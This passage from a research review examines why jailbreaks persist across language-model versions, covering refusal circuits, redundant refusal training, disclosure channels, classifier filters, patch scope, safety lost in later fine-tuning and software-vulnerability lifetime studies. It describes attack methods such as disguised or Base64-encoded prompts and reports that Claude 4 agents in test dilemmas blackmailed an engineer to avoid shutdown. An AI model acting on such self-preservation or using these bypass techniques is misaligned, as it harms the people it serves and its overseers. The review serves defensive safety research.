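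The training method also partly determines how a model refuses. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 base models to refuse in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They then traced each model's refusal circuit, the set of components that produce a refusal. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain fine-tuning was a single attention head. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP, the other main type of block in each layer, and after ORPO the largest effect was spread over several MLPs. Gemma's circuits differed from Llama's even when the training method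 was the same.

If a developer reuses the same refusal data and training method, the next model's refusals will probably be concentrated in a similar way. This is still a prediction, because none of these studies followed a refusal direction from one model generation to the next.

### Training several independent refusal directions

Coalson and Hong call current models fail-open, because disabling one part of the refusal mechanism leads them to comply. They propose fail-closed alignment, in which several mechanisms can each produce a refusal, so an attack has to disable all of them.

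The method starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests. It finds a direction that stops the refusals when switched off, then retrains the model to refuse with that direction off, so the model has to find another way to refuse. The next round finds a direction that stops the retrained model's refusals, switches off both directions and trains again. The process continues for ten rounds. On harmless prompts, the method leaves all directions on and uses a second training objective to keep the answers close to the original model's. The training set has 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones.

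| Model | Average ASR before | Average ASR after | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% → 96% |

Attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across all five models. Three of the six attacks ran a new search against each defended model, so the low rates aren't only due to outdated attacks. One attack that disguises the text still succeeded 21.5% of the time on the larger Gemma model, down from 82%. The best rival defence averaged 2.1%. That difference could be due to chance, but the rival defence made the models refuse more harmless questions.

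The main drawback is over-refusal, which increased on four of the five models, though the exact figures are rough because they come from only 50 XSTest questions. Conversation quality scores also dropped slightly on those four. The ten rounds of training need more computation than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, but very little compared with fully training a model.

The method seems to produce the intended redundancy. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the defended Llama 3 model, its attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version where each round switched off only the latest direction, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. But the last five directions in the defended model were barely active on any prompts, so the model may refuse partly through some mechanism that this analysis doesn't capture.

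Coalson and Hong normally had each model write its own refusals for the defence's training set. Training the smaller Gemma model on its own answers gave a 46.8% lower attack success rate than training it on ready-made answers with refusals from Llama 3. A developer who keeps an old set of prompts might therefore still gain by having each new model write fresh refusals, although this comparison covers one small model.

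### Separating the base model from the recipe

Successive model versions often share weights, data and training methods at once, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a weakness to persist. It is just as hard to explain why a weakness disappeared. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the institute kept the safety prompts but changed the base model, many of the answers, the way it built preference pairs, and the reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have affected a given jailbreak.

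The best way to separate these causes is to train the combinations that nobody plans to release. Suppose the publisher has an old and a new base model and an old and a new safety recipe. It builds all four chatbots and asks each for newspapers, diaries and other documents that might reveal the murderer. A person counts an attempt as successful if the answer contains the name. These ASRs are invented:

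| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 60% | 30% |
| New base model | 50% | 10% |

Only the chatbots in the top left and bottom right would normally exist, and they show a drop of 50 percentage points with no indication of its cause. The other two allow the publisher to divide it up:

effect of the new recipe alone: 30 − 60 = −30 points

effect of the new base model alone: 50 − 60 = −10 points

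interaction: (10 − 50) − (30 − 60) = −10 points

The recipe accounts for most of the improvement. A further 10 points, the interaction, appear only when the publisher changes both the recipe and the base model, perhaps because the new base model learns more from the new refusals. If the new base model had scored 50% with either recipe, the new recipe would have helped only the old model, and the publisher would have shipped a weakness that its earlier tests suggested it had fixed.

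An interaction can also hide a cause. Suppose the ASR is 60% for the original chatbot, still 60% when either the base model or the recipe alone is replaced, and 10% when both are. A developer who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered. This could happen if the old base model and the old recipe each contained a flaw that alone was enough to let the attack through.

Small interactions are hard to measure because the errors in all four rates add up. With 100 independent attempts per chatbot, the standard error of the interaction in the table is about 9 points, so a result of −10 could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error is just under 3 points. Training also adds random variation. Lambert and colleagues found that the average benchmark score of their 70-billion-weight model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 when only the random seed changed, so each combination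 needs several training runs. The publisher should also search for new attacks on every chatbot as well as replaying old ones.

The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues come close to a real version of this design, with three base models instead of two. They sent each trained model 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers:

| Base model | ASR after supervised fine-tuning | ASR after ORPO | Change |
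|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 21.8% | −26.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.2% | 3.4% | −40.8 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% | 18.8% | −16.5 points |

ORPO did better than plain fine-tuning on every base model, but by very different amounts. Qwen was the most resistant of the three after plain fine-tuning, while Gemma was by far the most resistant after ORPO. Someone who tested only one recipe would have picked the wrong base model for the other. ORPO needs pairs of answers and so used partly different training data, which means the gap between the two columns reflects both the method and the data.

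Training outside the safety recipe can also change a model's safety. To make version 3.1 of the larger Olmo 3 Think model, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for about three times as long, using prompts about mathematics, code, instructions and general chat. The model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although none of the prompts came from a safety dataset. In a two-by-two experiment, a developer should therefore hold the rest of post-training fixed, or treat it as a third factor and train eight models.

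The two extra chatbots require only post-training, which takes much less computation than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning took six hours on 32 GPUs for the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model and 50 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-weight one. Anyone with that much computing power could run the experiment on the Tülu and Olmo models, because Meta has released the Llama 3.1 base models and the institute has released its own, along with the post-training data and code. Only the developer can run it on a closed model. A point release that continues from a finished assistant is harder to test this way, because the old recipe has already shaped its weights. The developer would have to apply the new recipe to the original base model instead.

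## Fixes that do not last

A developer can usually block a known jailbreak without understanding its cause, by adding refusals to the training data or training a filter to catch it. Yet the same jailbreak may work again a version or two later, because the fix covered only the reported prompt or because later training undid the fix. Sometimes there was no fix, because the report never reached anyone who could make one.

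### Getting a report to the developer

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. It calls for the industry to adopt the norms of responsible disclosure from cybersecurity, where researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw before they tell the public.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. The forms have 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accept anonymous reports. Most forms have a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version or for how the reporter accessed it, such as through a website or another company's product.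 Without the version, a developer can't easily tell whether an old jailbreak has come back or never went away.

Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, don't cover every jailbreak. Google's AI programme defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three, and sends reports of harmful content to other channels. OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities and another for unsafe content. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw, so some developers may never hear of a flaw unless the reporter contacts each of them.

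Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which lets a reporter fill in one form with six required fields and send it to any number of developers, security agencies and databases. Software can read and route the reports automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but there is no evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. MLCommons also called for a new way to disclose evaluation findings, in a June 2026 essay that *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites.

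Software security also has shared identifiers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes how authorised organisations assign a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number to each flaw. A researcher can get one from an independent issuer even if the vendor never replies. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products. The AI Vulnerability Database also numbers its entries, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 vulnerabilities in it, none from after 2023.

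With a shared number, a developer could record that a new version still has a jailbreak reported against the old one, and a rival could check its own models for the same jailbreak. What the number should identify is less clear. If readers of the detective novel separately report the newspaper, the diary and the trial transcript, the publisher has three flaws or one, depending on why the prompts work, which researchers often disagree about.

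### Deciding what to fix

Developers have limited time and put most of it into preventing the most severe harms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tests the filters that protect Claude against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red teamers look for a single jailbreak that works on eight questions about such weapons. Anthropic counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it gets answers to more than five of the questions and a grading model scores each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

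Filters also have drawbacks. The first version Anthropic published added 23% to computing costs and blocked 0.38% of real traffic. A system that covered every minor harm as thoroughly would presumably block more. One model AISI tested was far harder to break on biological misuse than on other harmful requests, which suggests that developers knowingly tolerate some less serious jailbreaks. Outside testers have similar priorities. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, covers only chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

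Quick repairs are a reasonable policy for many harms. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rapid Response* that a developer can rely on them when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to do serious harm. They aren't enough when a single answer could directly cause substantial harm. Peng and colleagues also note that people may try a jailbreak on something minor, such as a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous, which gives the developer a chance to notice.

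But the same jailbreak may then work on the dangerous request. The unpatched DeepSeek jailbreak, for example, worked on requests about weapons of mass destruction as well as cyberattacks. A developer should therefore judge a jailbreak by the worst request it works on, which may be much worse than the one originally reported.

### Blocking one prompt or the whole class

Suppose 100 prompts make the detective chatbot name the murderer, and each report the publisher receives contains one of them at random. If each fix blocks only the reported prompt, the expected number of reports before the publisher has blocked them all is

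100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

If the prompts belong to ten classes of ten and each fix blocks a whole class, the publisher needs far fewer:

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29

This is a simple case of a model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), where one repair can cover a whole family of attacks. Real reports aren't random, and nobody gives the publisher a list of the classes, but a broad fix still has a clear advantage.

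Peng and colleagues tested whether one example is enough to block a whole class of attacks. They gave the defender one successful attack from each of six published methods. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, aimed at various harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input filter on these and on harmless prompts. Averaged over three models, the filter reduced the methods' success rate by 99.6%, as judged by a Llama 3 model. When the researchers altered the methods, for example by switching to a different cipher, the reduction was 93.6%. Overall, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time, compared with 12% when the filter learned from the original examples without imitations. The attackers in this experiment didn't adapt to the defence, and the researchers acknowledge that real attackers might.

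Later filters also do much better on attack methods they have seen than on new ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing filters stopped as few as 12% of attacks that used methods missing from their training data. A filter that learned from new attacks as they arrived stopped all of them after a median of two updates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes another self-updating filter, which detected 93.9% of attacks from more than ten families. Repairs to ordinary software can also be too narrow. In *P2Patch* (2026), about two in five repairs that had passed their own check could still be bypassed.

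A fix can also be too broad. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 harmful requests that eight open models had answered, 50 for each model, and tried to repair four of the models. Their repairs leave the weights unchanged and push the model's internal activations towards refusal while it runs. For each request, another model wrote 19 close variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, which the repaired model should refuse. It also wrote 10 harmless prompts with similar structure or wording, which the repaired model should answer. They used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals.

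The table compares two of the four repair methods. AST steers equally on every prompt, while AlphaSteer is designed to steer only where needed. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful prompts refused and the second is the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Model | No repair | AlphaSteer | AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% / 98.6% | 92.5% / 94.2% | 95.6% / 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% / 99.2% | 73.2% / 95.8% | 89.9% / 63.2% |
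| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% / 97.1% | 87.7% / 73.8% | 88.4% / 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% / 98.8% | 65.8% / 94.8% | 87.1% / 28.4% |

On Gemma, AlphaSteer preserved nearly all the harmless answers but missed about a third of the harmful prompts. AST missed fewer but refused most of the harmless ones. This kind of damage can easily go unnoticed in a general test. CAST, a third repair method, lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by only 0.07 percentage points, but it lowered the share of harmless prompts Llama answered by 26.3 points. The harmful variants were all rewordings of one request, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show that a repair had covered a whole class of weakness.

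Anthropic had a similar problem with a different kind of failure. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

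However, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. Training on a different dataset, in which users face the dilemma and Claude advises them, matched the best test result with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million and also improved the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the original failure came mostly from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools.

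They warn that training on cases close to a test can hide a problem without solving it, but they consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as "susceptibility to a specific jailbreak". That seems right if the jailbreak is narrow. But a developer often can't tell whether it is from one report, and replaying the reported prompt after the fix won't show this either.

### What a filter carries to the next model

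In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, while a developer can update a separate classifier much more often. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week, using its own judgements of the new prompts as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. The method works only if attacks change gradually enough for the detector to label most of them correctly. To catch unfamiliar attacks, the researchers added a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from its harmful request, then tries the jailbreak with other harmful requests.

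A new model may be able to use its predecessor's filter, depending on what the filter reads. The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts with a probe, a simple formula that calculates a harm score from the model's internal activations. If that score is high, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The system then combines the two:

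final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The classifier can move to another model because it needs only the text. The probe has a weight for each of Sonnet 4.5's activations, and in a model pretrained from scratch, the activations in the same positions would mean something different, as in the rotated networks that Gupta and colleagues described. The probe might still work on a point release with similar activations. For a new generation, the developer would have to train a new probe, though it could reuse much of the old training data.

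Even a classifier carried over unchanged may protect the new model less well, because it has to understand what that model writes. Anthropic's previous system judged answers without seeing the requests, and it missed some in which Claude had replaced chemical names with innocent words or written in riddles. The newer classifier reads both sides of the conversation. Disguises also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. A more capable successor might lose less accuracy, or use disguises that a small classifier can't decipher.

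Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours testing the Sonnet 4.5 system and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older system. They found no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But these vulnerability counts are small, and experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

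A filter protects only the products it runs in and the kinds of output it checks. If the publisher scans the detective chatbot's replies for the murderer's name, the scan will still work on the next version's text, but not on any pictures it produces. If a game studio licenses the same chatbot without the scan, the newspaper prompt will work there, because the model never learned to refuse it.

### Losing a fix in later training

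A fix trained into a model is present in every copy of that model, but further training can weaken it. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured this effect by fine-tuning a Mistral and a Llama 3 chat model on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six possible orders.

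They also tested rehearsal, which means mixing earlier examples into later training so that the model doesn't forget them. For each task, they added the same 500 examples from WildJailbreak: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. The model could learn from these in two ways, which appear as separate terms in the training loss:

loss = task loss + β × loss on the stored answers + α × squared difference from the original model's outputs

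With β = 1, the model learns to give the stored answers. With α = 1, it learns to keep its outputs close to those of the original model, which is a form of distillation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the model with neither setting, with each alone, and with both. The table shows averages over three of the task orders. ASR is the share of 240 plain harmful requests from HarmBench that got harmful answers, according to the benchmark's judge model. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest questions that WildGuard classified as refused.

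| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No rehearsal | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Original outputs | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Without rehearsal, both models became less safe in every task order, even though none of the tasks were related to harm. Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, and both models were least safe when the science questions came last. Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without rehearsal, so a developer who checked only those wouldn't notice the loss of safety.

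Rehearsing the original outputs mostly preserved the model's existing behavior, good or bad. This worked well for Llama, which was fairly safe to begin with, but Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests. A developer using this method to protect a fix would have to rehearse the repaired model's outputs, including its responses to the patched jailbreak, because rehearsing an older version's outputs could preserve the weakness.

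Tracking the refusal direction wouldn't reliably show whether a fix had survived either. In Mistral, training on the original outputs left the direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.976), but attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time. Training on the stored answers rotated the direction much further (cosine similarity 0.718), but attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time.

The models were small, and the researchers tested them on plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. A company that trains its own models would also usually include more than 500 safety examples. But a fix for one jailbreak may be a small part of the training data, and it could be lost even if the model still refuses plain harmful requests.

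A new generation starts from a different base model, so the developer has to teach it the fix again. Reusing the same examples may not give the same result. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Examples that taught one model a broad lesson might therefore teach the next a narrower one.

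### Pressure to refuse less

Many fixes also make a model refuse harmless requests, and users complain. After the publisher blocks the newspaper prompt, for example, the detective chatbot may also refuse to write a birthday poem about the inspector. To correct this, the publisher adds examples of harmless creative writing to the next training mix. Those examples resemble the newspaper prompt, so the chatbot may start answering it again.

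Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured a similar trade-off. With both kinds of rehearsal, Mistral refused about 60% of harmless questions from OR-Bench-Hard, which were chosen to sound dangerous, compared with 13.0% for the original model. They then replaced the 350 harmful and 150 harmless examples with 250 of each.

| Task order | Stored examples (harmful / harmless) | ASR | Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard |
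|---|---|---|---|
| Science, German, code | 350 / 150 | 8.3% | 58.8% |
| Science, German, code | 250 / 250 | 13.8% | 48.0% |
| German, code, science | 350 / 150 | 6.7% | 64.6% |
| German, code, science | 250 / 250 | 7.9% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, and the attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points. The smaller rise is only three more harmful answers out of 240, and the comparison covers one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

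Ford and colleagues found that newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, but fewer refusals don't necessarily mean weaker safeguards. Anthropic's newer filter system blocked 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.073% with the older one, and red teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities less often. The newer system had more information because it processed whole conversations and the model's activations. A developer who only made the old filter less sensitive would not gain that information.

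### Copies that can't be patched

When a company runs its model only on its own servers, it can replace a vulnerable version for everyone at once. If it has released the weights, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, it can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone switch to it. Anyone who has the weights can also leave out filters and repairs that act while the model runs.

Models fine-tuned from the vulnerable version may keep the weakness, as some did in experiments by Tan and colleagues. People who download the repaired version can still lose the fix if they fine-tune it for their own tasks. Both of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models lost some of their safety when trained without rehearsal.

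## What research on the lifetime of software vulnerabilities shows

For about twenty years, security researchers have measured how long flaws survive from one version of a program to the next. Flaws survive because developers keep old code, copy code between products and write fixes that are too narrow, and jailbreaks may survive for similar reasons. Most jailbreak studies compare success rates on two or more models, but researchers could use the methods of the software studies to measure how long a jailbreak lasts.

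### Dating a vulnerability

A vulnerability's lifetime in the code runs from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. Open-source projects keep a dated record of every change, called a commit, in a version control system such as Git. The commit that fixed a flaw is usually easier to find than the one that introduced it, because many entries in the US National Vulnerability Database link to the fix, while nobody noticed the flaw when it entered the code.

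Researchers therefore work backwards from the fix. Git has a command called "blame", which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, ran it on every line that a fix had changed or deleted, and took the most recent date as the start. This gives a minimum lifetime, because someone may have edited a faulty line later for an unrelated reason. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, also ran it on lines next to new code, and took a weighted average of the dates:

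estimated start = Σ (times blamed × commit date) ÷ Σ (times blamed)

Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in January 2020 by changing four lines. Three of them date from January 2015, and the fourth from January 2019, when someone renamed a variable. Li and Paxson's method gives a lifetime of one year. The weighted average dates the flaw to January 2016, for a lifetime of four years. If the flaw came from the older lines, its true lifetime is five years.

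Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both methods on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had traced. The true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days. Li and Paxson's method underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average, while the weighted average overestimated them by 117 days. The weighted average's errors have a standard deviation of over 900 days, which makes it unreliable for any single vulnerability, so the researchers used it only to study groups of at least 20.

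### How long known flaws lasted

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, dated flaws by reading old source code. They studied 15 releases, spanning seven and a half years, of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, and 87 of them (62%) were already in the first release studied. The share of old code was similar, with at least 61% of the lines in the last release unchanged since the first. The median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years, counting from the first release. The true figure is higher, because some old flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

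Studies covering more programs also found that flaws last for years. Li and Paxson examined 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. The median lifetime exceeded 438 days in half of the projects. A third of the vulnerabilities lasted more than three years, and one, in the login system Kerberos, lasted 21 years. Severe flaws were not noticeably shorter-lived than minor ones.

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 large projects and found a mean lifetime of 1,501 days and a median of 1,078. The mean ranged from 758 days for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to 3,169 days for the network tool tcpdump. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw was about as likely to be fixed at one age as at another. A mean of 1,501 days implies that about 22% of the remaining flaws are fixed each year. These figures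 cover only flaws that someone eventually found and fixed.

It is less clear whether old software gets safer. Rescorla could not rule out, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate, in which case finding and fixing them may do little good. Ozment and Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD, from 58 reports of old flaws in the first half of their study to 28 in the second. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both programs became more secure with age, but today's developers didn't necessarily write safer code.

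In Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, the average age of fixed flaws rose by about 43 days per year. The researchers think it more likely that developers add flaws at least as fast as they fix them, while the code as a whole gets older, than that developers add few new flaws and are gradually clearing out the old ones. The second explanation would be good news, but if it were true, the lifetimes would no longer follow an exponential distribution, and they still did.

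### Flaws that someone kept secret

Public databases can't show how long a flaw stays hidden after an attacker finds it. Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private group's collection of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities) for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the research organisation RAND. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and the flaws behind many of them were still secret.

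Some of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the data on their lifetimes are what statisticians call censored. Leaving those flaws out would make the typical lifetime look too short, since they include many of the longest-lived. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Among the 127 exploits with suitable data, the median time to public disclosure was 5.07 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The mean was 6.9 years, but calculating it required a mathematical model to extend the survival curve beyond the data.

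The collection came from one group, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls it small and potentially idiosyncratic. The lifetimes also differ in kind from those in the other studies:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter, old flaws only | First OpenBSD release studied | First report or repair | Median of at least 2.6 years |
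| Li and Paxson | Latest earlier change to the repaired lines | Fix | Median project: 1.2 years, a minimum |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Estimated introduction | Last fix | Median 3.0 years, mean 4.1 |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private discovery | Public disclosure | Median 5.1 years, mean 6.9 |

A study of jailbreaks would have to make the same choices. It could measure a weakness's lifetime from the release of the first model that had it or from the first time someone exploited it, and these dates may be several releases apart.

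### Very old flaws found by AI

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so it must have entered the code in the late 1990s. The flaw was present for most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and during the longer study that followed, but neither study could have counted it because nobody had reported it.

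Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes several flaws, including a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. That is more than five times the mean lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues had calculated for FFmpeg. These finds show that reports can fall because the available methods have stopped finding flaws, rather than because few are left. The earlier averages could still be right for the flaws they covered.

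Similarly, when a better search finds a new kind of jailbreak on the latest model, the weakness may look new even if every earlier version had it. A tester can check by running the attack on the older models, if they are still available.

Finding the flaws was also much quicker than fixing them. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes verification, disclosure and patching as the new bottleneck. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's figures for open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic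 for withholding details. However, the project had begun only in April, so many of the reports were probably just weeks old. This is another case of censoring, because the 6% counts only patches known so far and may be a poor estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that will eventually be patched.

### Legacy code and inherited weights

OpenBSD clearly shows how flaws persist in legacy code, the old code that developers keep in new versions. The closest equivalent is a point release of a model that starts from its predecessor's weights. But further training can slightly change weights throughout a network, while unedited code stays the same. That may be why the fine-tuned models in Tan and colleagues' experiments inherited only some of their parents' weaknesses.

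An inherited flaw can also be harmless until something around it changes. Ablon and Bogart describe one that was exploitable in the 64-bit version of a system but not in the 32-bit version. Similarly, GPT-4 became vulnerable to attacks encoded in Base64 once it could decode them.

Code changes can also remove a flaw by accident. In the RAND data, 21 of the 207 exploits stopped working on current versions because developers had revised the code for other reasons, without anyone publicly identifying the flaw. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits end this way. Later changes can easily undo such a repair because nobody knows to preserve it. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a memory error that entered the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in 2015. A programmer removed it about a year later while tidying the code, someone else brought it back six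 months after that while adding a feature, and a proper fix followed within a month. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, also regained an old flaw.

A jailbreak can presumably disappear in the same way, for instance when a developer changes the training data to improve a model's writing. If the developer never knew about the jailbreak, it will have no record showing that a later change could bring the jailbreak back.

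One advantage of keeping old code is that people have had years to find and fix its flaws. In Chromium, Alexopoulos and colleagues found a growing gap between the average age of all code and the average age of the flaws that developers fixed. They suggest that some of the oldest code has few flaws left to find. A model generation with entirely new weights gets little of this benefit, because the repairs were made to the old weights.

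### Copied code and reused safety data

When programmers copy code into another product, they copy its flaws, and a later fix to the original doesn't reach the copy. Ablon and Bogart found an example in a Microsoft product, where a flaw let attackers escape a sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain untrusted programs. Someone had adapted the code for a non-Microsoft product. Microsoft eventually patched its version, but the flaw in the other product was still undiscovered, and the private group had working exploits for both.

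A mistake can also recur throughout one project. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe one CVE that covers missing checks in the Linux Bluetooth drivers for several manufacturers' devices. Five commits introduced the problem over eight years. Fixing only the first driver would have left the others vulnerable, whether the programmers copied from one another or made the same omission independently.

Gaps in reused safety data could spread between models in a similar way. If someone added missing examples to WildJailbreak, the models already trained on it wouldn't change until their developers retrained them.

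Copied code, however, is easier to trace than a gap in a safety dataset. A programmer who knows about a faulty function can search other programs for the same lines, and the same small repair will often work in each. A gap in a dataset leaves nothing to search for in the finished model, and adding the same refusals to two models may not have the same effect.

### Incomplete patches and variants

Some software patches fail to close the hole they were meant for. To estimate how many, Li and Paxson looked for vulnerabilities with more than one related commit and found 682. For 242 of these, every commit came within 24 hours, so the developers had probably just split one fix into parts. The researchers then read the commits for 50 of the remaining 440. In 26 cases the first patch had been incomplete, and in 17 it had caused a new error. Scaled up to all 3,094 vulnerabilities, this gives:

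incomplete patches ≈ 440 × (26 ÷ 50) ÷ 3,094 ≈ 7%

patches that caused new errors ≈ 440 × (17 ÷ 50) ÷ 3,094 ≈ 5%

Fixing an incomplete patch typically took another six months. The true rates are probably higher, because the method found a later commit only if its description mentioned the CVE number or the earlier commit. It would also miss most variants (separate flaws that come from the same mistake), because a variant reported later often gets its own CVE number.

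Variant analysis means looking for these related flaws as soon as one turns up. The analyst works out what mistake caused the reported flaw, describes it in general terms and searches for other places where the same mistake could occur. For the Bluetooth flaw, that would mean checking whether other drivers lack the same test.

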